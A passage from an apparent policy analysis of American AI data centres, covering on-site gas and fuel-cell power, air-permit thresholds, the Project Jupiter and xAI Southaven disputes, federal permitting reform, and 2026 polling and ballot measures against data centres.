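The $100 billion comes from SemiAnalysis's model and is far above the firm's earlier figures. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote of tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave $10 to $12 billion for a company that rents out AI computers. Microsoft's contract with the cloud company Nebius supports that lower figure. Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of capacity in New Jersey, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, a $5 billion plant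 costs about five months of revenue.

The high and low figures describe different businesses. Nebius rents out machines, while a developer such as Anthropic uses them to sell a more valuable product. But developers also need compute for training, experiments and free users. If 30 percent of a developer's compute served paying customers at SemiAnalysis's rate, its revenue would average $30 billion per gigawatt across all its compute.

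Revenue also has to pay for the chips and buildings, which cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. The last column below adds the plant's cost to that figure. Neither column deducts running costs.

| Yearly revenue per GW | Time to cover the $5 billion plant | Time to cover the whole $43 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6 months | 4.3 years |
| $11.6 billion (Nebius contract) | 5 months | 3.7 years |
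| $30 billion (illustration) | 2 months | 1.4 years |
| $100 billion (SemiAnalysis) | 18 days | 5 months |

The value of an on-site plant depends on how much a developer gains by not waiting for the grid. Scaled up, the Carnegie Endowment paper's estimate for a year's delay is about $5.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a $5 billion plant would roughly cover its cost if it saved one year and would be a good investment if it saved two or three. On-site power can therefore make sense even without SemiAnalysis's revenue figure, if the plant opens well before the grid connection would have.

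### Tenants, gas and machines

Many projects stall before construction because developers cannot get financing. Lenders want a reliable tenant with a long contract, and tenants want a credible opening date. To offer a credible date, the developer has to pay deposits on generators, and it needs a loan to pay them. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the example of Fermi America, which promised to build the world's largest private grid in Texas. The company said on its website that the project was under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. Fermi had no tenant, so it could not raise the money to build.

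Musk's company avoided this problem by building a plant for its own use, probably with shareholders' money. Other developers sell the building and the power plant as a package, or bring in a specialist such as VoltaGrid, which owns the generators and sells electricity under a long-term contract. If separate companies build the data centre and the power plant, the tenant may have to pay for a finished data centre without power, or for a power plant with no data centre to supply.

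A nearby gas pipeline is of little use to a plant unless it has enough spare capacity. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has contracted enough gas for about 750 MW of engines, about a seventh of the 5,230 MW in its air permit application. Texas lets developers build their own pipelines with relatively little regulation, but the developer of a private line cannot force landowners to sell access, so one refusal can change the route. Elsewhere, even a short pipeline takes time. A 13-mile line in Louisiana, for utility plants that will serve a Meta campus, is due to open 19 months after its federal filing. In New Mexico, the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter still had no approved route when it missed its August 2026 deadline.

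Turbines have become harder to get. In December 2025, smaller turbines took one to three years to arrive. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that turbines had sold out, with the first open production slots after 2030. Buyers can get one sooner by taking over someone else's order. In one such deal, the price was 16 percent above the original, or 46 percent with all costs included.

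Developers have turned to piston engines, which utilities seldom want. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, and one of them, INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year to around 10 GW by 2030. Engines need more maintenance. A 2 GW plant might need 500 of them, and if each needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, staff will service about 40 a week. Fuel cells are quick to install, but Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, was making only 1 GW a year in mid-2026. Project Jupiter alone is supposed to use 2.45 GW.

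### Running without the grid

The chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, so a data centre's power demand can change sharply within a second. Thousands of heavy spinning generators absorb such changes on the grid, but an off-grid plant has only its own machines. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can twist and wear out a turbine's shaft. The company added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load.

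Short circuits are a separate danger. A circuit breaker detects one by the surge of current and cuts off the faulty section. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but the electronics in batteries, solar plants and fuel cells limit them to 1.2 to 2 times. A site that relied on these sources alone might not produce enough current to trip its breakers. The site can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply the missing current and help steady the system.

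Both problems have known remedies, but engineers have not yet used some of them at this scale. Fuel cells adjust too slowly for sudden changes in demand, so they rely on supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, whereas the largest precedent is 58 MW.

### What the sceptics doubt

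Several experienced energy developers think these plants will not run reliably. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers* (2026), the energy investor Jigar Shah argued that companies had not worked out how to run them around the clock, even with unlimited money. Aaron Zubaty, whose company Eolian builds large energy projects, expected old machines and long chains of small generators to cause breakdowns and cost overruns. The plants' developers replied that they could use spare gas plants or backup generators.

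The newspaper also reported that gas plants are typically down for maintenance for a third or more of the year. If so, the fleets that Pandey and colleagues propose are too small. With a third of the machines out of service, 26 engines would supply about 190 MW on average and nine turbines 180 MW, both short of the 200 MW required. Pandey and colleagues assume much less downtime, and few large off-grid plants have run long enough to show which estimate is right.

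Some on-site power plants have failed. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a Virginia data centre that lost its turbines for 24 hours in July and ran on diesel generators. By comparison, the average American grid connection fails for about six hours a year. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time, although problems with cooling equipment were part of the cause.

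Some buyers can tolerate such interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for 99 percent availability at many of its AI data centres, which allows 88 hours offline a year. At the Nebius contract's rate, losing that 1 percent costs $116 million per gigawatt, far less than a year's delay would. Shah and Zubaty have a stronger case against plants that serve paying users around the clock, and against designs that might damage their own machines and stay offline for months.

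The operating record also comes mostly from one company. xAI's two sites account for 1.5 of the 2 GW that Thomas found, and the older one now has a grid connection. This is good evidence that on-site power can supply a site until it connects to the grid, but weak evidence that a site of a gigawatt or more can do without the grid permanently.

Forecasts for on-site power differ. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Goldman Sachs expected them to meet a quarter to a third of added demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Even Brock Andrus, whose company Joule is building an off-grid campus in Utah, agreed at a Latitude Media conference that off-grid projects would probably be a small fraction of what gets built. Cleanview expects 5 to 13 GW of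 generators to be operating at the end of 2027. Delays like those that permits have already caused would be enough to keep the total near 5 GW.

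## Permits

An on-site power plant lets a data centre avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it requires additional permits. A data centre on the grid mainly needs local permission to build and an air permit for its backup generators. A campus with its own gas plant needs a more demanding air permit, and often a new pipeline, which requires its own approvals.

| Approval | Who usually decides | What they examine |
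|---|---|---|
| Land use and building | City or county | Location, noise, traffic, safety |
| Air permit | State, or in some places a county | Pollution from turbines, engines and backup generators |
| Power-plant siting | State, where its law requires this | Location and effects of the plant |
| Gas pipeline | FERC for interstate lines, a state agency for others | Need, route, environmental effects |
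| Work in rivers and wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency | Damage to water and habitats |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Environmental effects |

A developer can pursue these approvals at the same time, but the last one to arrive sets the opening date. The official review period starts only once the agency considers the application complete, which can take months. Hearings, lawsuits and design changes can add further delays.

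### How air permits work

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main federal rules, and states issue most of the permits. Regulators start from a plant's potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release in a year if all its equipment ran nonstop at full output. The most important pollutants for gas plants are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which can cause asthma attacks.

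Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 250 MW plant whose pollution controls hold nitrogen oxides to 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour:

*250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams = 219 million grams, or about 241 short tons a year.*

American air permits use the short ton, which is 907 kilograms. At this rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. With the Shackelford campus's ratio of generators to computers, that would support only about 160 MW of IT capacity.

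The total for each pollutant decides which permits a plant needs:

- A plant below the federal lines needs a construction permit from the state or county, with at least 30 days for public comment.
- At 100 tons it also needs a federal operating permit, known as Title V. This adds monitoring, reports and fees but no new emission limits, and the developer can apply up to 12 months after the plant starts running.
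- Above 250 tons it has to go through a major-source review before construction. The developer must install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data.

The 241-ton plant is nine tons below the threshold for major-source review, but it needs an operating permit. For combined-cycle plants, the major-source threshold is 100 tons. Regulators must by law decide on a complete major-source application within a year of receiving it, but nobody publishes national data on how long they take.

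The limits are stricter where the air already fails the federal ozone standard. The last column below applies the emission rate from the example.

| Area | Major-source line for nitrogen oxides | Largest plant below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that meet the standard | 250 tons | 259 MW |
| Northern Virginia, Phoenix | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Chicago, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | 50 tons | 52 MW |
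| Dallas, Houston | 25 tons | 26 MW |

In polluted areas, a major new plant has to meet the lowest achievable emission rate. Its owner must also buy cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons from other local polluters for each ton the plant adds.

A developer can avoid the major-source review by accepting a legally enforceable cap on hours, fuel or emissions. If a plant could emit 500 tons at full output but its permit limits it to 245, regulators treat it as a minor source. Raising the cap later triggers the full review as if the plant were new. Regulators may also count several units on one site together, so dividing a plant on paper does not necessarily avoid the review.

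States can add their own stricter rules, and they issue permits at very different speeds. Texas authorised a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, for a fee of $900. In Ohio, a 73 MW fuel-cell plant for Amazon needed both an air permit and a separate siting approval, and the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit. Holbrook and colleagues warn that a quick permit is weak evidence that a project has a tenant, financing or gas.

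### Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter for OpenAI near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, with 1.3 GW of planned IT capacity. In September 2025, Doña Ana County's commissioners approved $165 billion in government-backed bonds for the campus. Two residents and a local nonprofit sued a month later, accusing the commissioners of voting on an incomplete application.

In November the developers applied for permits for two gas plants on the campus. They proposed limits of 249.97 and 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities* (2025). Each limit was just below the 250-ton threshold, but together the plants would emit almost twice that amount. At full output, the second plant could have emitted 521 tons, more than twice its proposed limit. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity,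 an environmental group, said the developers had split the project to avoid monitoring its effect on the air.

The state's Environment Department told the developers that a limit 1.1 tons below the threshold was "not practically enforceable" (KANW, *NMED says data center Project Jupiter’s air quality applications ‘incomplete’*, 2025). It also asked for more information about diesel generators and turbine emissions. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department announced that it intended to issue the permits. The public then submitted about 7,155 comments, and the department agreed to hold a hearing. On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew both applications and announced that they would use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead.

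The new 2.45 GW plant would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92 percent less than the turbines. That is less than 0.002 grams per kilowatt-hour if the plant runs at full output all year. Its emissions would be well below the major-source threshold, but it still needed a state permit and, because of public interest, another hearing.

The department first set the hearing for October 19, then moved it a month earlier after Oracle met Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, according to KSFR's *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (2026). It also had to overhaul its comment website after receiving many fraudulent comments supporting the project. The hearing officer recused himself after environmental groups accused him of bias towards the developer.

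On August 23 the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit process at the request of New Energy Economy, an advocacy group. The group argued that the rules gave the public too little chance to obtain evidence and test the developer's claims. The court unanimously rejected the group's petition in mid-September and lifted the stay, as KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) reported.

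In October, newly released emails showed that a second round of modelling, which the department had requested, had doubled the estimated pollutant concentrations. New Energy Economy asked the new hearing officer to dismiss the application. A day later, Oracle announced changes that would cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

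The changes included a cap on the fuel cells' output but did not reduce planned IT capacity. If the whole 35 percent cut came from lower output, the plant would average about 1.6 GW. That is roughly what 1.3 GW of computers would need with cooling and other losses, so Oracle may have given up little power that it expected to use.

The late revisions also meant more work for the state, whose lawyers called the application "not ready for primetime". A decision was due by November 23. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the power plant's developer, waived that deadline rather than risk a denial, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. On November 3 the company and the state asked to cancel the hearing, by then set for December 7. The department could not estimate how long its review would take, according to KRWG's *State, developers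 ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

More than 4,000 people were working on the site in October, and the data-centre buildings were nearly complete. But construction of the fuel-cell plant had not begun, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

The gas pipeline is late as well. New Mexico refused to let it cross state trust land, and the state's attorney general told FERC that its environmental review was inadequate. A dozen other states urged FERC to approve the line quickly. On August 14, a day before the line was due to open, the pipeline company Transwestern postponed the opening to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028.

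Even with a permit in November, the fuel cells would therefore have had no gas for about five months. The developers could have used that time to start building the plant, so each further month without a permit makes it more likely that the permit, rather than the pipeline, will determine when the plant opens.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI took the opposite approach with Colossus 2 and ran turbines before it had an air permit. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, had permitted the turbines at the company's first data centre. For the second, xAI built the data centre in Memphis but put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a site that an affiliate had bought in July 2025. This gave Mississippi control of the air permit.

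Mississippi allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months without a permit because they were "temporary" and would stay on flatbed trailers. In March 2026 its Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. The NAACP estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold. If those figures are right, the turbines could emit about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the rate in the worked example. The court has not ruled on the figures.

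In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Colossus 2 supported crucial national security operations. The court refused in October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government could end the lawsuit.

On October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that the Clean Air Act's provision for citizen lawsuits was constitutional. The ruling let the case proceed, but she had not yet decided whether to halt the turbines in the meantime.

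By July the site had 59 turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

xAI has so far saved a great deal of time by installing turbines without permits. It began installing them in Southaven within about a month of buying the site, whereas Project Jupiter still had no permit a year after its first application. But xAI's approach depended on a cooperative state regulator, and a court could still impose penalties or shut down the turbines. A company that needs outside lenders might find that risk harder to take.

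### Benefits and costs of review

Project Jupiter's permit process led to a much cleaner design. Planned emissions of nitrogen oxides fell from almost 500 tons a year to 37, in a county that the American Lung Association has long given a failing grade for ozone. Planned greenhouse gas emissions fell from more than 14 million tons to 5.7 million, which is still more than three-quarters of the combined emissions of Albuquerque and Las Cruces. In KUNC's *Oracle revises plans for massive Project Jupiter data center to reduce emissions* (2026), Oracle's Julia Robin said residents' concerns about air pollution and water use led to the switch to fuel cells.

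Public notice mattered because New Mexico holds a hearing on such a permit only if someone outside the project asks for one. The department's own checks also mattered, because the modelling it requested doubled the estimated pollution.

The delay is expensive. At the rate in the Carnegie Endowment paper, losing a year of a 1.3 GW campus would cost about $7 billion over the campus's life. But the developers caused part of the delay by proposing limits so close to the threshold and by changing the design twice. The state caused some of it by moving the hearing and losing its hearing officer, and the court's stay added almost four weeks.

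Avoiding the major-source review may not have saved the developers any time. If they had filed a complete major-source application in November 2025, the law would have required a decision by November 2026. But they would probably have needed a year of air monitoring first, so that route might have been just as slow.

### What Washington has changed

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. A data centre on private land usually needs no such review unless it needs a federal permit or uses federal money. NEPA matters more for interstate pipelines, some transmission lines and projects on federal land.

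President Biden's executive order of January 2025 offered developers sites owned by the Defense and Energy departments. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on the order, said in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits. Tim Fist, a policy researcher interviewed alongside him, added that it also automatically triggers review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

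President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It directed agencies to make federal land available, look for ways to exempt large data centres from full NEPA reviews, and speed up other federal permits. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it cannot approve a rezoning or issue a state's air permit.

A year later, in July 2026, a data centre near Boulder City, Nevada, became the first to win approval on public land. Solis reports in *Citing data center, tribal sovereignty fears, Nevadans push back* that the approval was rescinded after Boulder City and the Center for Biological Diversity sued. The developer needed fewer local permits on federal land, but the city could still challenge the project in court.

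EPA's January 2026 turbine rule tightened one part of the process. The rule confirmed that all but the smallest turbines fall under a federal emission standard, so developers cannot claim the exemption for portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year. New large turbines that run continuously must also limit nitrogen oxides to five parts per million in their exhaust. In practice, developers must install a catalyst from the start, but the catalyst also makes it easier to stay below the tonnage thresholds. The Southaven turbines had an exemption under a Mississippi rule, so the case there will test how far a state can depart from the federal standard.

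Congress has made the largest change. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Opponents have 150 days to challenge an environmental review, down from six years.
- Only people who commented during the public comment period can sue.
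- A court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but cannot cancel the project's approval.

The law also makes data centres pay for the grid upgrades they require and limits future administrations' power to revoke permits.

Supporters of the law include labour unions, clean-energy companies and the oil and gas industry. Federal reviews often take five years or more, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars of projects. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed the law. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argued that agencies would still have to hold public meetings but that the law made NEPA "toothless", according to UPR's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026).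 If a court cannot stop a project while an agency corrects its review, the project may be finished before the correction can affect it.

The law had changed little in practice by early December, and agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. The law should help most with long transmission lines and pipelines, which need federal approval and attract lawsuits. A pipeline like Project Jupiter's could benefit, although Transwestern hopes to open that one before the new procedures are due.

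Project Jupiter's air permit is a state decision, and the new law's limits on NEPA lawsuits do not apply to it. Governor-elect Deb Haaland will take office in January and choose who leads the Environment Department. She has promised to pause large data-centre development on her first day.

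## Public opposition and elections

Haaland was one of many candidates for governor who promised to restrict data centres and won in November 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, tracked the positions of 34 winners. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 32 of them supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centres).

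Public opinion on data centres changed within about a year. In September 2025, a poll by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, found Americans evenly split, with 44 percent in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, 75 percent opposed a data centre in their community, according to a Heatmap survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

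### What pollsters asked

Gallup first asked about data centres in a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of respondents opposed building one in their area to support AI, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49 percent opposed to a local data centre. Unlike Gallup's, its question let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, which is close to Gallup's result.

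Repeated polls are better evidence of change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent opposed local data centres in June and July, while 14 percent supported them. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share opposed to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to half in October.

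Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 percent of voters in NBC News's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Three weeks later, Rasmussen Reports published a lower figure in *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, but results from different pollsters don't reliably show whether opposition has fallen.

Many people object mainly to having a data centre near them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. A developer who gives up on one town may therefore meet the same resistance in the next, even if most people in both towns accept that the country needs data centres.

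### Bills, water, noise and taxes

Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) shows that opinion of data centres' effects worsened over seven months. The table gives the percentage of adults who called data centres "mostly bad" for each item.

| Effect on | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 54 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 49 |
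| Local jobs | 15 | 24 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 21 |

Jobs and tax revenue are the main benefits developers offer a town. In August, about as many people thought data centres were good for these as thought they were bad. Views were similar whether or not people lived near a data centre, so opposition does not seem to depend on living near one.

The order of grievances depends on the question. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned heavy use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, lost land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. In a late October survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills came first at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain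 on the grid at 15 percent each and water use at 13 percent.

Some opponents distrust the industry or their own officials. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centres themselves.

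Growing dislike of AI does not explain the rise in opposition. Annenberg found that opinions of AI's effect on the country stayed the same between spring and summer while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Among people who used AI often, 60 percent opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it.

Opponents also object to tax breaks. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that this will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials close their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

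### Data centres and household bills

The best evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM, the grid operator whose auctions have fallen short of their reserve targets. Its capacity payments, which go to power plants for being available when supply is tightest, rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. The $12.5 billion increase is about $187 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory, although businesses pay part of it.

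A small increase in demand can raise these payments sharply because the auction generally pays every plant the highest bid needed to meet demand. Suppose a region needs 100 GW of capacity and the highest accepted bid is $30,000 per megawatt. The total cost is $3 billion. If data centres add 5 GW of demand and the highest accepted bid rises to $100,000 per megawatt, every plant receives the higher price. A 5 percent increase in demand then multiplies the total cost by 3.5, to $10.5 billion.

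Data centres caused only part of the jump in PJM, since plant closures and stricter accreditation reduced supply. But PJM expects data centres to cause nearly all the growth in its peak demand up to 2030, so they will probably cause a larger share of any future increase.

Several studies, summarised in the America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, dispute that data centres have been a major cause of higher household electricity prices. S&P Global Ratings compared states between 2021 and 2025 and concluded that data centres were "not currently the predominant driver" of rising prices. Pyle and Simmons found no statistically significant link between the concentration of data centres in a state and faster price increases. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that renewable-energy mandates and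 spending on the grid mattered more than data centres.

The institute is an advocacy group that wants more coal, gas and nuclear plants, but the studies should still be taken seriously. New customers can lower prices by sharing the fixed cost of power lines. However, comparisons between states can miss some price increases, because PJM covers 13 states and a data centre in Virginia can raise capacity prices for a household in New Jersey. The period S&P studied also includes only seven months of the higher PJM payments.

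Data centres could therefore have contributed little to the national rise in bills up to 2025 and still be raising bills in PJM now. Even the America First Policy Institute wants data centres to provide or buy their own power and pay for the grid equipment they need. In a University of Houston poll cited by Lundry, 76 percent of Texas voters already expected a new local data centre to raise their bills.

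### The ballot measures

Between January 1 and November 4, 2026, Americans voted on 47 local measures about data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. The 46 include rejections of measures that would have helped a data centre. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) takes these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

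Other counts use a different period or a different definition:

| Count | Period | Measures | For tighter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | 2026, to November 4 | 47 | 46 |
| Ballotpedia | November 3 only | 41 | 40 |
| Lundry | November 3 only | 47 | 46 |

The first and last rows match by coincidence. Ballotpedia's 47 includes six votes held earlier in the year, whereas Lundry found 47 on election day alone. He counted seven moratoriums in Maine, while Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists four measures there, so at least three of his six extra measures were in that state. The Washington Post's figure of at least 38 counts jurisdictions, some of which voted on several measures.

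In February, the council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for a data centre, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on each. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November voters still overturned all four rezonings, with about 80 percent voting against them.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures on Ballotpedia's election-day list. Across the country, voters approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, many of which apply only to large sites. Several set the limit at 25 MW, which allows ordinary data centres but nothing close to the gigawatt campuses that AI companies want. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

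The wording of a measure affected its support. According to Lundry, the side that wanted restrictions averaged 79 percent in votes on a particular project but only 51 percent in votes on procedural rules that did not mention data centres. The industry's only win was in a procedural vote in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the town's 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects, which is weak evidence that they wanted a data centre.

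These results show strong opposition in the places that voted, but they come from a small and unusual part of the country. Lundry's 47 contests drew about 260,000 votes in all, and residents often had to organise against data centres to get a measure on the ballot.

### Texas, Ohio and Congress

Texas matters more to the industry than any of the towns that voted. It had 170 planned data centres in February 2026, according to Pew, including several of the largest AI campuses. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres.

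Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won, and Democrats also won the Texas House but not the state Senate, so she will need Republican votes to pass lasting restrictions.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports such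 a ban.

Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause as well. Democrats also gained control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Quarshie 2026, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big*). They can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump supports data centres and can veto a federal restriction.

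### Other reasons for the result

During the campaign, candidates and their supporters spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats spent over three times as much as Republicans. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor.

That 56 percent was the lowest figure among five issues, behind government corruption at 90 percent, the cost of living at 89, the war in Iran at 74 and immigration enforcement at 73. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, driven in part by frustration with the economy.

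TrueDot tested how much the wording of such questions matters by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33 percent said yes. Three percent of the sample named data centres as the most important issue. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the comparison between random halves is still useful, and it suggests that NBC's question may have inflated the issue's importance.

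The August survey in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after its researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Opposition to data centres may have led some voters to support Democrats, but voters who had already turned against Trump may also have turned against data centres because he had championed them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for their party.

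Data centres probably helped some Democrats, but the polls cannot show how much. Even a secondary issue could have decided a race as close as Ohio's, because a five-point margin disappears if one voter in 40 switches sides. Abbott's defeat is harder to attribute to data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who ran a Republican Senate campaign in Texas in 2014 and now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier and firmer position would have helped Abbott but doubted that he would have won.

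### What a moratorium does

A city usually imposes a moratorium by refusing to process applications while it writes new rules. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres until June 30, 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August and was still debating its zoning rules in November. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a tied vote, and the council then passed a 135-day one by seven votes to five.

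Some moratoriums have no immediate effect. Boise, Idaho, approved one on November 10, when no developer had applied to build a large data centre there. Others may come too late to affect a project. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), state laws often protect existing approvals and "vested rights", which let a developer who has reached a certain stage continue under the old rules. Local restrictions will therefore mostly affect data centres not yet started, and may benefit owners of approved sites by reducing competition.

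More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout (2026), a left-wing news site that opposes the data-centre boom. Even if the figure is right, it is a small share of the country's tens of thousands of local governments, and developers can try to build elsewhere. A statewide moratorium would be much harder to avoid. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by the time Annenberg published its summer survey. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

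### Lawsuits and lost projects

Many legal disputes are about whether residents may vote on a project. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes one in Independence, Missouri, where opponents of a tax incentive for a data centre petitioned for a referendum. The city said its charter did not allow a vote on that subject. Supporters of the referendum sued, and in March a judge ruled for the city.

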